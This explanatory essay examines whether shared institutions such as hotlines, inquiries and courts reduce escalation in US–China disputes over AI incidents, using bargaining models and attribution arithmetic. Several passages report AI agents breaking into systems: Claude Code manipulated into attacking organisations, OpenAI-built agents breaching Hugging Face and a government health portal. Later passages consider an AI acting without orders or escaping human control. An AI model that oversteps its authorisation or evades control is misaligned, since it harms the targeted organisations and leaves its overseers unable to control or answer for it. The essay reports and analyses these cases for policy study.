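# Do shared institutions reduce escalation when states dispute AI incidents?

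## The disputes, the institutions and what would count as an answer

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into the networks of several government agencies, including ones that the CIA and the FBI use. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, China's embassy in Washington replied that Beijing cracks down on hacking, objected to the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China" and called for new international rules. No court, agency or panel that both governments accept has standing to examine the charge.

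An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes or enables harm, or in which someone steals or copies the system itself. Some incidents cause disputes between states, and some of those disputes escalate, meaning that a government moves to a more hostile step, from protest to sanctions, counter-intrusion or force. A shared institution is a standing arrangement that both states have accepted, which can be anything from an alert line to a court. The claim to be tested is that escalation is more likely when the two states have no such institution. *Accountability for harmful cyber activities*, an article from an Oxford institute for technology and justice, argues that negotiation, fact-finding, arbitration and litigation may help states to de-escalate cyber disputes in general, as well as to settle them.

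The claim raises two questions. The first is whether the lack of a common institution raises the risk of escalation at all. The second is whether that lack matters more or less when attribution (establishing who is behind an incident) is difficult. It could matter more because a government that cannot tell who attacked it has more use for a neutral inquiry. It could matter less because that government also has more reason not to retaliate, and the inquiry may lack the same evidence.

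### Three kinds of dispute

In an AI-enabled intrusion, the two sides mostly disagree about a fact, such as who was responsible. Several recent cases involve AI agents. Unlike a chatbot that only answers messages, an agent can also operate computer tools and act on a person's behalf, according to The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*. It can work for long periods with little supervision. In November 2025 the US company Anthropic reported that hackers had tricked its Claude Code model into attacking about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic said "with high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. China's embassy called this "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed the attribution when Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first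 autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* appeared. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how the company had identified the attacker as Chinese-backed.

In such cases China denies carrying out the operation rather than claiming it was entitled to, so the dispute depends on evidence about which system acted, who operated it, and whether a state ordered or allowed the operation. A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and attackers then repurposed it, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. An investigator who knows where the tool came from therefore still knows little about who ran it. There may not even be an operator who wanted the intrusion. VOA, the US government's international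 broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The United States and China also accuse each other. In August 2026, US authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the announcement lacked evidence, then raised China's charge that the US National Security Agency had attacked the centre that keeps China's national time. He said Washington had never responded to that charge. *China rejects US cyber smear*, published in Global Times, reported both statements. Because Global Times is a Chinese state-run paper, its report is good evidence of what Beijing alleges but not of what happened.

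Copying a model raises a different problem, because the sides disagree about the rule as well as the facts. A model's value lies mostly in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer. In distillation, which is less direct, a rival puts great numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers until it acquires similar abilities. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that US agencies charged four Chinese developers with this in September 2026, citing breaches of American companies' terms of use, and that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and distillation "a common practice". An inquiry could count the questions and trace the accounts, but the governments could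 still disagree about whether anyone had done wrong, because terms of use bind a company's customers and create no obligations between states. Weight theft is closer to an ordinary intrusion, since few governments would defend it openly and the accused will normally deny it.

States may dispute a capability lead even when no incident has occurred, because one fears that the other will soon have AI good enough to shift the balance of power. An investigation of past events cannot settle such a dispute, because it is about the future. US and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to four people who attended, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls, which Beijing sees as a way to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security advisor at the time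 of the talks, later told the Los Angeles Times that China sees any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). States may also dispute the proposed institution itself. In 1946, the United States offered under the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites one study's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

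Real disputes mix these types. On the day the US agencies published their distillation charges, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", which combines a complaint about copying with a claim about who will be ahead. Sorting disputes by what is mainly contested is still useful, because an institution that can establish facts may be unable to resolve a disagreement about rules, and even less able to ease fears.

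### Five things an institution can do

"Institution" covers arrangements with very little in common, so it helps to split it by function.

Notification means telling the other government that something has happened. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is the familiar example. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the United States and China were setting up a channel for serious AI incidents in November 2026. Notification can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, if it believes the message.

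In a consultation, states meet and explain themselves, with no one in charge of the outcome. The weakness of this approach, as the 2024 consultation in Switzerland showed, is that each delegation can arrive wanting to discuss a different subject.

A fact-finding inquiry establishes what happened without ruling on who was legally at fault. Air-accident investigators, for example, work out why an aircraft crashed and leave liability to the courts. The Atlantic Council and RAND, two US research organisations, have proposed independent bodies that would attribute cyber operations and could refer cases onward. These proposals, which give states only a limited role, "have not gained traction", according to Just Security's *Will Victims of Cyber Attacks Soon Get Their Day in Court?*. More recent ideas put states in charge, for instance through a treaty-based inquiry body or a list of experts governments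 could call on.

To adjudicate is to rule on competing claims as a third party. The International Court of Justice is the best-known body that does this for states. In 1981 the United States and Canada agreed to submit a dispute over their maritime boundary to the court.

If a state ignores a judgment of the Court, its opponent can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) notes. The United States and China can each veto Council action, so enforcement against either one over its objection is hard to imagine.

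One body can combine several functions. The Court, for example, can both find facts and judge. But a government usually gives up more control as it moves from notification towards enforcement, which is one reason alert lines are easier to agree on than courts. This difference also means that evidence that one function works is not enough to show that another does. If hotlines prevented wars, that would be only weak evidence that a tribunal could calm a dispute over distillation.

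### Why the courts seldom reach these disputes

The main obstacle to having a court settle a dispute between governments is consent. The International Court of Justice cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative, and it can hear one only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do so by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, or by making a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has made one. The Court's judgments bind only the parties to the case.

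The United States and China cannot bring disputes against each other under the International Court of Justice's general compulsory jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, and The World Factbook lists China as having submitted no declaration. States that have accepted this jurisdiction can also limit their acceptance later. Canada sharply narrowed its declaration in August 2023, adding among other things a requirement of six months' written notice before certain proceedings. In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) treats this change as an effective withdrawal.

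More than 300 treaties contain a clause that allows certain disputes to go to the Court. Just Security gives the example of a person who, with one state's approval, hacks another state's air traffic control, and an aircraft crashes. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against civil aviation, obliges its parties to punish such acts severely, and if one state refused to prosecute or extradite the hacker, the other might take the refusal to the Court. This would work only between states that had accepted the clause, and only because the hack affected aviation. Nothing comparable covers the copying of a model. Companies cannot appear before the Court, so if Anthropic or OpenAI is the victim, its government must adopt the complaint as its own.

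Governments often prefer to avoid legal disputes. According to Just Security, major cyber powers tend to call operations against them "malicious" or "irresponsible" rather than "unlawful", since a rule against such operations would limit their own freedom to conduct them. Litigation is also slow and expensive. Outside the cyber field, however, states are litigating more often. They filed nine cases at the Court between April 2023 and 2024, around four times the earlier annual average. Smaller states that suffer serious cyberattacks may have more to gain from a ruling than the great powers do.

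Proving who was responsible is also difficult. Intelligence services may know who broke into a network because they are inside the intruder's network themselves, and they would lose that access if they showed a court how they know. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes technical attribution (tracing the origin and methods of an operation), political attribution (publicly declaring who is responsible) and legal attribution (treating the conduct as the state's own under international law). It found no uniform standard of proof. For charges of exceptional gravity, the Court has asked for evidence that is "fully conclusive". Outside a courtroom, the European team held that international law prescribes no specific standard, while the Chinese team held that a state must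 reach some threshold before it retaliates, though they were unsure whether anyone could define it.

In their account, a state is not responsible for private hackers' conduct under the rule on instructions, direction and control merely because it tolerates them, funds them or gives them tools. A victim may therefore be right that a government tolerated an attack but still be unable to legally attribute the attack to that government. The European team adds, however, that a state has a duty to stop an ongoing wrongful operation from its territory. Chen and colleagues expect AI to make attribution harder, because a system that acts with little human intervention obscures the human agency on which state responsibility traditionally rests.

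### A ladder of escalation

Courts being mostly out of reach, governments respond by themselves. Their options run roughly in this order:

1. A government protests, or denies a charge.
2. It publicly names the other state as responsible.
3. It takes unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion, such as expelling diplomats or imposing many kinds of sanctions.
4. It takes countermeasures, acts that would normally break international law but that a victim may use to make the wrongdoer stop. A counter-intrusion that disables the attacker's servers could be one.
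5. It threatens or displays military force.
6. It uses force.

Attribution matters more as a government's response becomes more severe. Accusing the wrong state is embarrassing, but taking a countermeasure against it may itself be unlawful. A public accusation alone gives no legal basis for a countermeasure. Chen and colleagues describe the prevailing view as a sliding scale, on which a more severe response calls for stronger proof.

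A government can choose not to escalate. Asked about the Artex intrusions, President Trump said, "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us." The disputes described so far have stayed on the lower rungs of the ladder. They have involved accusations, denials and, over distillation, a Chinese threat of "resolute countermeasures", a phrase that need not carry its legal meaning in a ministry's statement. Conflict datasets count a militarised dispute only when a state threatens, displays or uses force, which starts at the fifth rung. Findings based on them may therefore not apply to what keeps states from imposing sanctions.

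### Why there is no direct test, and what can stand in for one

The ideal study would compare how far many similar AI disputes escalated, some between states that share a given institution and some between states that do not. There are too few disputes for that. Anthropic called the campaign it disclosed in November 2025 the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention, and many of the best-known disputes since then involve the same two governments. There is also no comparison group, because no pair of rival states has had a working institution for AI incidents long enough to show results. Trump's dismissive response might mean that institutions are unnecessary, or only that he wanted calm relations with Beijing that month.

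More cases would not remove selection effects, the bias that arises because states choose which institutions to join and institutions choose which crises to enter. States that already get on join more readily, which makes an institution look effective, but an institution that mostly steps into the worst crises looks ineffective.

The evidence has to be indirect, and each kind covers a different gap. Formal models of bargaining specify what each government knows and wants, so they can be used to test whether the claim is coherent and which function of an institution would change a government's choice. They cannot show how often real governments are in that position. Statistics on past disputes can help estimate that frequency, but they are weakened by the selection effect and the high threshold for a militarised dispute. Survey experiments address selection by randomly assigning who reads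 about, say, a neutral finding of blame, though participants risk nothing by sounding belligerent. Past inquiries show how real governments received real findings under pressure, but only in a handful of cases, which were not chosen at random.

Historical cases also apply to AI only by analogy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and reports the usual objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. She argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show what will not work. That seems right for a warning such as the Baruch Plan, but the comparison seems weaker as support for any particular new body. The AI disputes of 2025 and 2026 are directly relevant, but nobody can rerun them with an institution in place.

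A convincing answer would therefore need consistent findings from several of these sources about the effect of the same institutional function on the same part of the escalation ladder. It would also need to explain why that effect should hold when no one is sure who, or what, was behind the incident.

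## What bargaining models say a third party can do

Many scholars of international relations blame war on anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can stop them from using force. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that anarchy leaves states free to fight but does not explain why they fail to find a settlement both would prefer. Both sides lose something by fighting, and both know this beforehand, so they would do better to agree at once on a settlement that reflects the likely result of a fight and avoid those losses. The same objection applies to the claim that AI disputes escalate because states lack a shared institution. Anyone who makes that claim has to name something the institution would do that two governments cannot do by negotiating.

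In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, each want as much as possible of a divisible prize. If they fight, one wins the whole prize and both suffer losses from the fighting itself. With those losses measured as a share of the prize's value, A will accept any settlement that gives it more than its chance of winning minus its own losses. B will accept any settlement that gives A less than A's chance of winning plus B's losses. Since both states suffer losses, B's limit lies above A's, and both prefer any settlement between the two limits to fighting. Fearon calls this gap the bargaining range. It exists if the states accept that A has some true chance of winning, if they are not risk-seeking, and if the prize is divisible. He doubted that indivisibility prevents many settlements, because governments can add money or other issues to a deal to compensate the side that gets less.

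He found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it. The other is private information. B knows how strong it is and how much it is willing to suffer, and A does not. A can ask, but B has a reason to exaggerate, since seeming tough gets it a better offer. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to talk that way whether or not it meant to fight. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking, because a bluffing state would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

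States also hide their strengths. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Fearon notes that Japan could not simply announce how good its forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. A state that reveals its capabilities may also make itself vulnerable, as an intelligence service would if it showed a court how it traced an intrusion.

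A third party could therefore help by supplying the missing information, provided that it has the information and that the disputants believe it.

### A worked example

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as concessions in a dispute over copied AI models. "Conflict" here means any action that is costly to both sides, including sanctions, counter-intrusion and war. A would win a conflict with probability 0.6 and bear a cost of 10 whether or not it wins, so conflict is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A. B would win with probability 0.4, and its cost is either 5 or 30, but only B knows which. Conflict is worth 40 − 5 = 35 to a low-cost B and 40 − 30 = 10 to a high-cost B.

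A demands some amount, and B either accepts or fights. Both types of B accept a demand of 65, which leaves them 35, but only a high-cost B accepts a demand of 90, which leaves it 10. If A thinks that B is high-cost with probability h, then demanding 90 is worth 90h + 50(1 − h), or 50 + 40h, to A. That is more than the safe 65 when h is above 0.375. At even odds, demanding 90 is worth 70, so A demands 90, and half the time B fights. This happens even though neither side has made a mistake and a settlement that both could have accepted was available throughout.

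Now an inquiry reports B's type, and it is right 90% of the time. If it reports that B is high-cost, A becomes 90% confident of that and demands 90. If it reports that B is low-cost, A's estimate of the probability that B is high-cost falls to 10%, and A demands 65. Conflict now happens only when B is low-cost and the inquiry reports that B is high-cost, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

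An inquiry that is right 60% of the time does not change A's demand. Even when it reports that B's costs are low, A still sees a 40% chance that they are high. That is above the 37.5% threshold, so A demands 90 anyway. The inquiry affects A's behaviour only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time. Just past that point, the risk drops from 50% to under 19%, so a modest improvement in a poor inquiry may have no effect or a very large one.

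The result is different if A initially thought B only 30% likely to be high-cost. Without an inquiry, A would have made the safe demand and there would have been no conflict. Suppose an inquiry is right 70% of the time. If it reports that B is high-cost, A's estimate rises from 30% to 50%, and A now demands 90. B is low-cost in half of those cases, and conflict follows. The inquiry therefore raises the overall risk of conflict from 0 to 21%, which is the 70% chance that B is low-cost times the 30% chance that the inquiry is wrong.

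| How often the inquiry is right | Risk of conflict if A first thinks high cost 50% likely | Risk of conflict if A first thinks high cost 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| No inquiry | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 28% |
| 70% | 15% | 21% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Information makes escalation less likely when A would otherwise have risked a demand that B might reject, but it can make escalation more likely when A would otherwise have been cautious. A perfect inquiry does no harm in either case, because A then always makes a demand that B accepts. The danger comes from a report that is reliable enough for A to act on but still sometimes wrong.

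The example also suggests why states disagree about whether to have an inquiry. In the 30% case with a 70% inquiry, A's average share rises slightly, from 65 to about 67, so A would want one. A high-cost B would not, because its expected share falls from 35 to 17.5. In the 50% case with a 90% inquiry, A gains 5.5, and B also gains a little if it must decide before it knows its type. Both could then sign up in advance. They are less likely to agree once a dispute has begun and B knows that it is the high-cost type.

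It is hard to say which column describes the present AI disputes. President Trump shrugged off the Artex intrusions, which might mean the United States has been acting like the cautious A. If so, an inquiry that found China anxious to avoid a confrontation could make Washington bolder.

These figures are only probabilities. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later critique of Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A model of this kind can show whether an institution raises or lowers the risk of conflict, but not that it would have prevented a given one.

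### Where the information comes from

The inquiry in the example finds out B's costs itself, but a mediator often knows only what the two sides tell it. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) examines that situation with a very similar set-up, in which one country's cost of fighting is either low or high and the other country makes a single offer.

States have the same incentive to lie to a mediator as to each other. In the worked example, a high-cost B gets 35 if it passes for low-cost and 10 if A learns the truth. If B expects the mediator to pass its answer on, B will tell the mediator what it would have told A. If B expects the mediator to keep the answer secret, it can answer honestly without losing anything, but A learns nothing. Fey and Ramsay proved that a mediator can achieve only what the two states could have achieved by talking to each other, as long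 as the secret is the cost of fighting and each state can always fight rather than accept a deal. This holds for a mediator with any preferences and for any procedure, including private meetings. In their reanalysis of data on 688 interstate disputes, mediators who only carried information and had no source of their own had no significant effect.

An AI incident body that only heard statements from both governments would therefore add little information about how far each is prepared to go. It would need its own evidence. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He brought findings from American intelligence and war games about what a war would do to each country. They also quote another scholar's remark that few intermediaries both know more than the disputants and are willing to share what they know. An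 outsider may also be unable to find out some things, such as a government's resolve.

An intrusion leaves records on servers that an outsider could examine. Those records are evidence of what happened, but only indirect evidence of what either government would do next. The inquiry in the worked example reports on B's willingness to fight, which most fact-finding bodies are not set up to do.

### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

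Even a well-informed mediator has to persuade the states in a dispute. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to convince Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight to retake the islands. According to Haig, General Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but Argentina did not believe him until it was too late. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) built a model to explain this kind of failure.

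In the model, a mediator advises a state after receiving an imperfect signal about whether the state's opponent would really fight. A mediator who has no stake in the issue and only wants to prevent war will always report that the opponent is ready to fight, whatever the signal was, because urging restraint always lowers the risk of war. The state knows this and ignores the advice. A mediator who favours the opponent has the same credibility problem. The state will listen only to a mediator who partly shares its aims, because such a mediator would have told it to press on if the opponent were weak. But a mediator who favours the state too strongly also lacks credibility, because they would encourage a large demand even when the opponent was ready to fight.

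Kydd contrasts Haig with Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who in 1999 helped persuade Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to give way over Kosovo. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so Milosevic could believe Chernomyrdin's warning that NATO was prepared to invade. The comparison illustrates the model but is a weak test of it, because NATO had been bombing Serbia for months by then, which may have made the warning plausible whoever delivered it.

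NATO accepted a mediator who leaned towards Serbia because it wanted Serbia to believe that NATO would fight, and only a friend of Serbia could convey that convincingly. A state that is secretly unwilling to fight has more to fear from such a mediator, but Kydd argues that it will still accept one if others would read a refusal as a sign of weakness. That depends on what governments generally expect of each other. If they read a refusal as a sign of strength instead, the arrangement would fail.

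Kydd also found that a credible mediator can raise the risk of war, for the same reason as in the worked example. A state that would have made a large concession may hold out once a trusted adviser tells it that the opponent is weak. He thought this was uncommon in practice, because outsiders tend to step in when a state is already refusing to concede, and in those cases mediation either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. A standing body might be less selective. If its rules required it to report on every AI incident, it would also report on those that cautious governments were about to drop.

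### Mediation compared with arbitration

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares mediators with courts and arbitrators that can impose their decisions, and finds that the power to enforce makes no difference to the risk of war in its model.

In the model, an arbitrator meets each state in private, asks how strong it is, and then imposes a division of the prize. States agree to take part before they know the division. A mediator also meets each state in private but can only propose a division, and either state may refuse and fight. Real arbitration between states is usually weaker than the model's, since a state can lose a case and ignore the award.

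Putting numbers into the formulas shows how the mediator catches up. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a conflict would destroy a fifth of it. Each state has a 40% chance of being strong, and only that state knows whether it is. If both are strong or both are weak, each expects 40 from fighting. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state expects 60 and the weak one 20.

The best arbitrator gives equally strong states 50 each. When one state is strong and the other weak, it awards the strong one 57.5. This tempts weak states to claim that they are strong. To deter them, the arbitrator must sometimes give up when both states say they are strong, and the two then fight. In this example, it gives up in 62.5% of those cases. Two strong states meet 16% of the time, so the overall risk of conflict is 10%.

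A mediator cannot get a strong state to accept 57.5, because a strong state that knew its opponent was weak would rather fight for 60. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator therefore proposes 60 for the strong state three times out of four and an even split the fourth time. The average is 57.5, the same as the arbitrator would have awarded. The mediator also proposes an even split to two strong states when it does not give up, so a strong state that is offered 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. With these numbers the two are equally likely, so fighting would bring it 60 or 40, an average of 50, and it has no reason to refuse. The risk of conflict is again 10%.

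The mediator succeeds by withholding information. If it told the strong state that its opponent was weak, the even split would fail. Withholding also makes the weak state more willing to admit that it is weak, because the mediator will not always pass this on.

Enforcement power also makes no difference in the rest of the model. If strong states are rarer (under one in three, with these numbers), the arbitrator's best award to a strong state facing a weak one is 60, which the strong state would accept without being forced. If at least half of states are strong, an even split prevents every conflict and no third party is needed.

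Without a mediator, the two states could declare their strength to each other at a conference that sometimes breaks up when both claim to be strong. In the same example, the risk would be about 13%, compared with at least 40% if they exchanged no information. Most of the reduction comes from talks that both sides take seriously, and the confidential mediator lowers the risk by a few more percentage points. A consultative arrangement might therefore provide much of the benefit, although the shares due to talks and to mediation would change with different numbers.

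This seems to contradict Fey and Ramsay, in whose model a mediator adds nothing to direct talks. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference to what states hide. In Fey and Ramsay's model, states hide what fighting would cost them. An opponent's costs do not change what a state would get from fighting, so keeping the state uncertain about them will not persuade it to settle. When the opponent hides its strength instead, the state's own prospects depend on what is hidden, and uncertainty can keep it in a deal.

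The result requires a mediator that is impartial, has no information of its own, and reliably withdraws when it said it would. A mediator that tries for peace every time is no better than direct talks, because states can then bluff without penalty. An arbitrator that cannot withdraw does even worse, because no procedure exists that both states would agree to enter. A tribunal that has to decide every case it accepts might have this problem.

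The need to walk away may favor a standing institution over an envoy. Kydd's neutral mediator lacks credibility because it chooses what to say after it learns the facts, and by then it always prefers to urge restraint. A body that had to follow a published procedure would be less free to urge restraint regardless of the facts. Neither model includes such a body, so this is only a suggestion. If private information drives a dispute, the American and Chinese vetoes over Security Council enforcement may matter less than they seem to, and confidentiality may matter more.

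### How well the assumptions fit AI disputes

Secret evidence is a problem for every kind of third party. If an inquiry can publish server logs that both governments can check, neither has to trust the inquiry's motives. If it relies on intelligence it cannot show, the governments have only its word, and Kydd's reasons for doubting a peace-loving mediator apply to it. The outsiders with the best independent intelligence are also likely to be states with interests in the dispute. A panel with members chosen by each side might help, since each government would hear the finding from someone it had reason to believe, but disagreement among the members could make matters worse.

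Confidential mediation has a different weakness. The disputants would have to tell the mediator things they hide from each other, and in a dispute about hacking, either might reasonably doubt that the mediator's files were secure. Public fact-finding avoids this risk but cannot conceal one side's weakness from the other. A single body could struggle to do both jobs, because a government will be slow to confide in an organisation that may later publish a report on it.

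Whether a mediator helps also depends on what each government is hiding. If the secret is how much economic pain it would bear over copied models, Fey and Ramsay's result applies, and a mediator who relies on the parties' word will not help. If the secret is what an unreleased AI system can do, or how deeply a government has penetrated its rival's networks, the situation is closer to the one in which Hörner and colleagues found that a discreet mediator does better than direct talks. None of these models includes doubt about who carried out an intrusion, because they all assume that A knows whom it is dealing with.

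Companies fit these models even less well, because Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker. He considers it important that leaders may gain from a war while others suffer the losses, but he leaves that outside his argument. In AI disputes, companies hold much of the evidence, suffer much of the loss, and can act without a government. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign and publicly blamed the Chinese government for it. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep its logs from an international inquiry. In the worked example, if missing logs reduced the inquiry's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the inquiry would no longer have any effect on a state that was about to gamble.

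Companies can also change what a government has to lose. Suppose that sanctions on B would still hurt A's economy by 10, but would bring A's AI companies 20 by shutting out a competitor, and that A's government counts this as a gain. Conflict is now worth 70 to A, while a low-cost B will never concede more than 65. An inquiry that correctly identified B as low-cost could not create a settlement that suits both. Something similar could happen with counter-intrusions, if the intelligence they bring in is worth more than they cost. The bargaining range depends on the assumption that fighting is wasteful, which is safer for wars than for milder measures such as sanctions and counter-intrusions.

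The models also assume that B knows its own secret. An organisation whose AI agents have broken into someone else's system may not yet know what they did, or why. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) comes closer to this situation. Its mediator goes back and forth between the parties, helping each to learn, gradually and in private, what a settlement is worth to it. In the model, this always leads eventually to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee. An AI developer would also have to learn the facts of the incident, which the model does not cover. Still, the result gives some reason to prefer a body that stays in contact with both sides while they investigate.

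## How uncertain blame changes the decision to retaliate

In the bargaining models, each government knows who its opponent is, but the victim of an intrusion often has only a suspect. Retaliating against a guilty suspect may stop an attack still under way, discourage the next one or satisfy an angry public. If the suspect is innocent, retaliating means attacking a state that did nothing to the victim.

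Suppose a victim gains g from striking a guilty state and loses c from striking an innocent one. If the suspect is guilty with probability p, retaliation is worth pg − (1 − p)c, which is positive when p is above c/(c + g). If c is three times g, the threshold is 0.75. Milder responses have lower thresholds. If the victim loses half as much from a false public accusation as it gains from a correct one, accusing the suspect is worthwhile once p is above one third. When p is between one third and 0.75, a government therefore has reason to accuse a rival but not to strike it.

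### When an AI system may have acted without orders

After an ordinary intrusion, the victim asks whether the suspect ordered it or a third party did it and left traces that lead to the suspect. AI agents add the possibility that the suspect's own system broke in without orders from anyone.

Investigators would probably trace an intrusion to the suspected state's systems if the state had ordered it, and they would be just as likely to do so if its AI system had acted alone. They would be less likely to do so if a third party was responsible.

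| Explanation | Probability before the evidence | Chance of such traces | Product | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state ordered it | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| A third party did it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| An AI system acted without orders | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.375 |

The products add up to 0.72, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The probability that the incident was ordered is 0.50, so a victim whose threshold for retaliating is 0.75 holds back. A victim that never considered that an AI system might have acted alone would divide 0.36 by 0.36 + 0.09, get 0.80 and retaliate.

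These numbers are only illustrative, but the possibility that an AI system acted alone can matter even when its probability is well below 0.3. If the other two explanations keep their 4-to-3 ratio, a starting probability of 0.05 is enough to take the victim below its threshold, partly because 0.80 was already close to 0.75.

More careful tracing would not help much, because even if investigators ruled out a third party completely, the probability of an order would rise only to 0.57. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains why by dividing attribution into three levels: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. A finding at one level does not settle the others. The paper also cites the Tallinn Manual, a legal guide to cyber operations, under which traces to a government's infrastructure are "usually insufficient evidence" that the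 state was responsible.

To raise the probability of an order from 0.50 to above 0.75, the victim needs a further clue that is more than three times as likely if the state gave an order as if it did not. An intercepted instruction might be such a clue. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists leaders' communications, motives and the ownership of the servers involved among the clues that would remain even if AI carried out an entire attack. He also expects AI to help investigators combine evidence from more sources. But an attacker could direct AI to imitate another group's methods, which could make the traces less useful. If a third party in the example could leave the suspect's traces with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3, the victim would learn nothing from the traces, and the probability of an order would stay at 0.40.

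A guilty state can exploit this doubt by ordering an intrusion and then blaming a malfunctioning agent. Its victim will stay at 0.50 as long as no outsider can see the instructions. The excuse is not entirely new. Titan Rain, a series of attacks on American computer systems in the early 2000s, led back to internet addresses in China. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that rogue Chinese civilians, or another country laying a false trail, could have been responsible.

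A victim could weaken the excuse by holding states responsible for whatever their AI systems do. In the example, the probability that the suspect either gave the order or failed to control its system is 0.875, which is high enough to justify retaliation if the victim values punishing carelessness as much as punishing an order. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar policy in a conflict fought with rockets. In 2008 Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold it accountable for attacks by Islamic Jihad, a separate group. Edwards and colleagues wrote that Hamas had usually tried to restrain the group.

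This policy works only if the government can control the AI. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that threats might not deter a capable AI that had escaped human control, because it would be unlikely to share the incentives that make people fear punishment. The threat could still persuade a government to take precautions beforehand, but once an AI has escaped, retaliation would hit a state that may be trying to stop it.

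### Why one state's attacks encourage another's

A victim's doubts about who attacked it also affect states that are deciding whether to attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this with one defender and several potential attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain by attacking, and it loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it.

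The defender then receives a signal, which stands for everything it knows about a possible attack, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal can lead the defender to see an attack when none took place, miss a real one or blame the wrong attacker. The defender's payoff from retaliating is y if the target is guilty and y − 1 if the target is innocent, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender loses 0.75 by striking an innocent party, which is three times what it gains by striking the guilty one, and the threshold is again 0.75.

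An attacker compares its gain with how much an attack would increase its own risk of retaliation. It has less reason to hold back if the defender would probably blame it anyway, or would probably blame someone else.

Uncertain blame links the attackers' decisions even though none of them cares what the others do. When one attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they also attack more. Wolitzky told MIT News that always retaliating against Russia and China first would give North Korea and Iran "impunity to engage in cyberattacks".

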